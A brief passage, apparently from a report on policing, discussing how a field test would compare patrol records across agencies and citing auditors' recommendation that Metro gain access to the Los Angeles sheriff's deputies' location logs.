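A field test would need comparable patrol records from at least two agencies and a measure of how each ranks the targets. The location logs kept by the Los Angeles sheriff's deputies could supply some of this data. Metro's auditors recommended giving Metro access to the logs and examining whether the other forces could adopt the same system.
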